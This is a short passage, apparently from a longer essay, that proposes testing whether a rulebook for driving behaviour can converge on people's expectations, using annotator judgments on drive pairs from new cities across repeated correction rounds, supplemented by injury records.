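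Repeated tests on new situations could distinguish the two views. Researchers would settle on a rulebook, collect annotators' judgments on pairs of drives from a city it had not covered, and keep only the pairs on which nearly all annotators agree. They would then correct the rules and repeat the test in another city. If the error rate on new pairs kept falling while each round needed fewer corrections, requirements could converge on what people expect. If every city produced as many new exceptions as the last, a fixed list of rules probably could not cover every demand. The researchers would also need injury records, because annotators judge whether a drive looks reasonable, and one that does can still be dangerous.
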